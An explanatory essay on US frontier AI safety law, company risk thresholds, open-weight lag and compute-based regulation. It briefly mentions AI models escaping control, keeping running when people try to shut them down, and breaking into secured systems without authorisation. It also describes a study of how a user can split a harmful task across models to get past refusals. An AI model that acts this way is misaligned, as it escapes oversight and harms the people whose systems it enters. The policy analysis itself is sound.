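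The American state laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

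Before it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These internal-use summaries matter because a company's most capable model may be unreleased, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

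The states let developers set their own safety standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called an earlier draft of SB 53 a "light-touch approach" that prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans. A company could therefore set a very high threshold for danger and still comply, as long as it published the threshold and followed its own framework.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. From 2028, a large developer must each year hire an auditor that has no financial ties to it. The auditor may read the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit covers compliance with the law and with the company's own framework, so a company with a weak framework could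 pass.

The fines are small for companies of this size. New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has the same limits, and California's is $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model without filing a statement of their owners and contacts, but Illinois fines developers $1,000 a day for not filing.

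### Company thresholds and restricted releases

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open entirely new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

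OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

In April, Anthropic had restricted a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, for the same reason. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

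These rules depend on the companies' own judgement. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold called CB-2 for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, although without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A company has a financial interest in judging that its model falls below such a threshold.

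Anthropic also weakened its policy in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new version it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy therefore constrains Anthropic least in a close race, when it has the strongest reason to cut corners, although a pause by one company also achieves less when a careless rival is close behind.

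### How much time defenders gain

The reason for restricting the leading model is that its developer usually encounters a dangerous capability first. If the developer gives the model only to defenders, they have some time to prepare before attackers get an equivalent. Open-weight models limit that time, because anyone can run them and remove their safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

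If defenders get the leading model as soon as it is ready and use it to find and patch software flaws, the share of systems still vulnerable when open-weight models catch up depends on how quickly people install the patches.

| Time for the vulnerable share to halve | Still vulnerable after four months | Still vulnerable after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |
| One month | 6% | 0.8% |
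| Three months | 40% | 20% |
| Six months | 63% | 45% |

Four months could be enough for web browsers, which update themselves, but far too short for hospital equipment or factory controls that nobody has updated in years. Delays in sharing the model also leave less time for fixes. If the company takes a month to choose its partners and the vulnerable share halves every month after that, twice as many systems are still vulnerable at the end as if it had shared the model immediately.

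Another company could shorten this period by selling the same capability to everyone. The lead on Epoch's index has changed hands about once every seven weeks, and if the next leader did this, a third of systems would still be vulnerable in the one-month case. Restricting release therefore works much better if every leading developer does it. Restricted releases might also slow down open-weight developers, because some of their models learn partly from the outputs of leading models and would have fewer of these to train on.

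The same delay helps less in biology. The first Covid-19 vaccines took nearly eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, so even a seven-month lag would have been too short to get one authorised. Whether a delay protects people depends on the balance between attack and defence in each field.

### How cheaper training spreads old capabilities

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a few developers can stay ahead even while capabilities spread. The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls as chips become cheaper and algorithms improve. More developers can then afford to reach that level (the "access effect"), but every developer, including the richest, also gets a better model for the same money (the "performance effect").

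Suppose the cost of training a model of a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that costs $900 million today will cost $300 million next year and $100 million the year after, so a developer with a budget of $100 million can match today's frontier in two years. By then, a developer that spends $900 million again will have a model that would cost $8.1 billion to train today. The richer developer will still be two years ahead, although the poorer one will have every capability its rival has now.

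If costs fall by a factor of three each year, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's budget is ln *k* / ln 3 years behind. A four-month lag then corresponds to a budget about 70% of the leader's. If open-weight developers spend much less than that, they must also be catching up in other ways, such as copying the leaders' methods.

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large investors have a particular responsibility to test their models, share their findings and release the models carefully, because these investors will usually discover new capabilities first. They also warn that governments must prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available.

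A model with a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, does not become safer when better models appear. The danger may grow as more people get access to the model, unless defences improve. This weakens the case for looking only at frontier models, because under the weakest-link rule one person with an old model can be enough to cause the harm.

The California Legislature wanted SB 53 to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening companies behind the frontier. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that they keep following the frontier. If the threshold rises, the law could stop covering models that were at the frontier a year earlier, even though their abilities haven't changed.

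Leaving the threshold alone would not solve the problem, because algorithms improve. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer could match a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations by using about 3 × 10²⁵ a year later, which is below the state thresholds. After just over two years, the computation needed would also be below the EU's threshold. The Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law.

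### Whether training compute is a good test

Training compute is also a poor measure of capability if a system performs better with more computation at run time. SB 53's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the computation a model uses when it works on a task. Consider a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold, that finds a working attack on a program in 5% of its attempts. If its user runs it 100 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. A model above the threshold that succeeds half the time but gets only one attempt is less dangerous. Repetition suits this task especially well because checking whether an attack works is easy.

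Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, causes a similar problem because it can reproduce many of the larger model's abilities at a much lower cost. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the state's original law also covered some smaller models with capabilities similar to a larger one's if their training compute cost more than $5 million. The amended definition leaves these smaller models out.

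The best argument for using compute is that a developer can know the total in advance, whereas it can test a model's capabilities only after training at least part of it, and those tests may miss something. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify, and compute meets the first condition better than any capability test does. A compute threshold also doesn't have to settle how dangerous a model is, because the state laws use it to identify which developers must look for dangerous capabilities. What a developer does about those capabilities depends on the results of its own tests. Compute is therefore a reasonable first filter, but it excludes models that never reach the threshold.

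Some members of Congress have proposed regulating AI systems directly by their capabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when someone tries to shut it down (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The definition would apply to models of any size, but a developer might not learn that a system met it until the system was built. Leading models may already meet parts of the definition, since they have broken into secured systems without authorisation.

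### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a different remedy in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate frontier companies instead of particular models, such as companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development each year. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and uses models it has not released. The rules would also remain useful if companies changed how they build AI.

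Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would close some loopholes. A company that trained twenty models with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each would use twelve times the state threshold in total, but it would not be a frontier developer under the state laws because no single model exceeds the threshold. Their approach would cover the company if it spent enough.

The state laws already combine the two approaches. They apply only to companies that train frontier models, and a company's revenue then determines how many duties it has. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments replaced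 the spending test with California's revenue test.

Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous the company's models are. A start-up with billions from investors and few sales could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a safety framework. A company that used its best AI for its own research instead of selling it could do the same, and that is how one developer might get far ahead of the others. Research spending would be a better test in both cases.

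Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal identifies frontier developers better than model thresholds do, but a law about large companies does not cover a small group that downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. The proposal therefore helps little with capabilities that have already spread.

### Weaker models in combination

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a broader objection when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill, in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which also targets the largest models but requires much less of their developers.

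Weaker models can also be dangerous in combination. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that a user can break up a harmful task, give the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and give the rest to a weaker model that does not refuse. Every model in a patchwork of agents might even be below the legal threshold, and none of the four laws adds up the computation used to train a group of models from different developers.

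One reply is that the strong model contributes the hard part in such cases, so its developer can still reduce the danger by looking for suspicious series of requests. Another is that inspecting large developers takes less work for the same amount of risk. Suppose ten large developers each have a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, and 10,000 small ones each have a 0.001% chance. Each group would cause one incident every ten years on average, but an inspector would have to visit a thousand small developers to cover as much risk as by visiting one large one. Rules for large developers are therefore a sensible place to start, even if they don't address half the risk.

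Safeguards that work regardless of which model is used could address much of the remaining risk. If companies that make DNA to order screen each order for dangerous sequences, building a pathogen becomes harder with any model's help. Fixing software vulnerabilities likewise makes systems harder to attack with any model.

### Proposals since October 2026

Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had not yet passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. But Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and the leading federal bill has changed since then.

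That bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and it would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the state laws gives officials an emergency power like this. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers.

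On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two original sponsors, published an outline that would preserve stronger state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). This would direct attention to the most capable systems before release, when a fault could still pass to their successors. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

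The dispute over state laws is partly about how fast capabilities spread. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a provision that would override state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". If open-weight models stay four months behind the frontier, then by the end of those three years every capability the frontier had reached four months earlier will be available to anyone.
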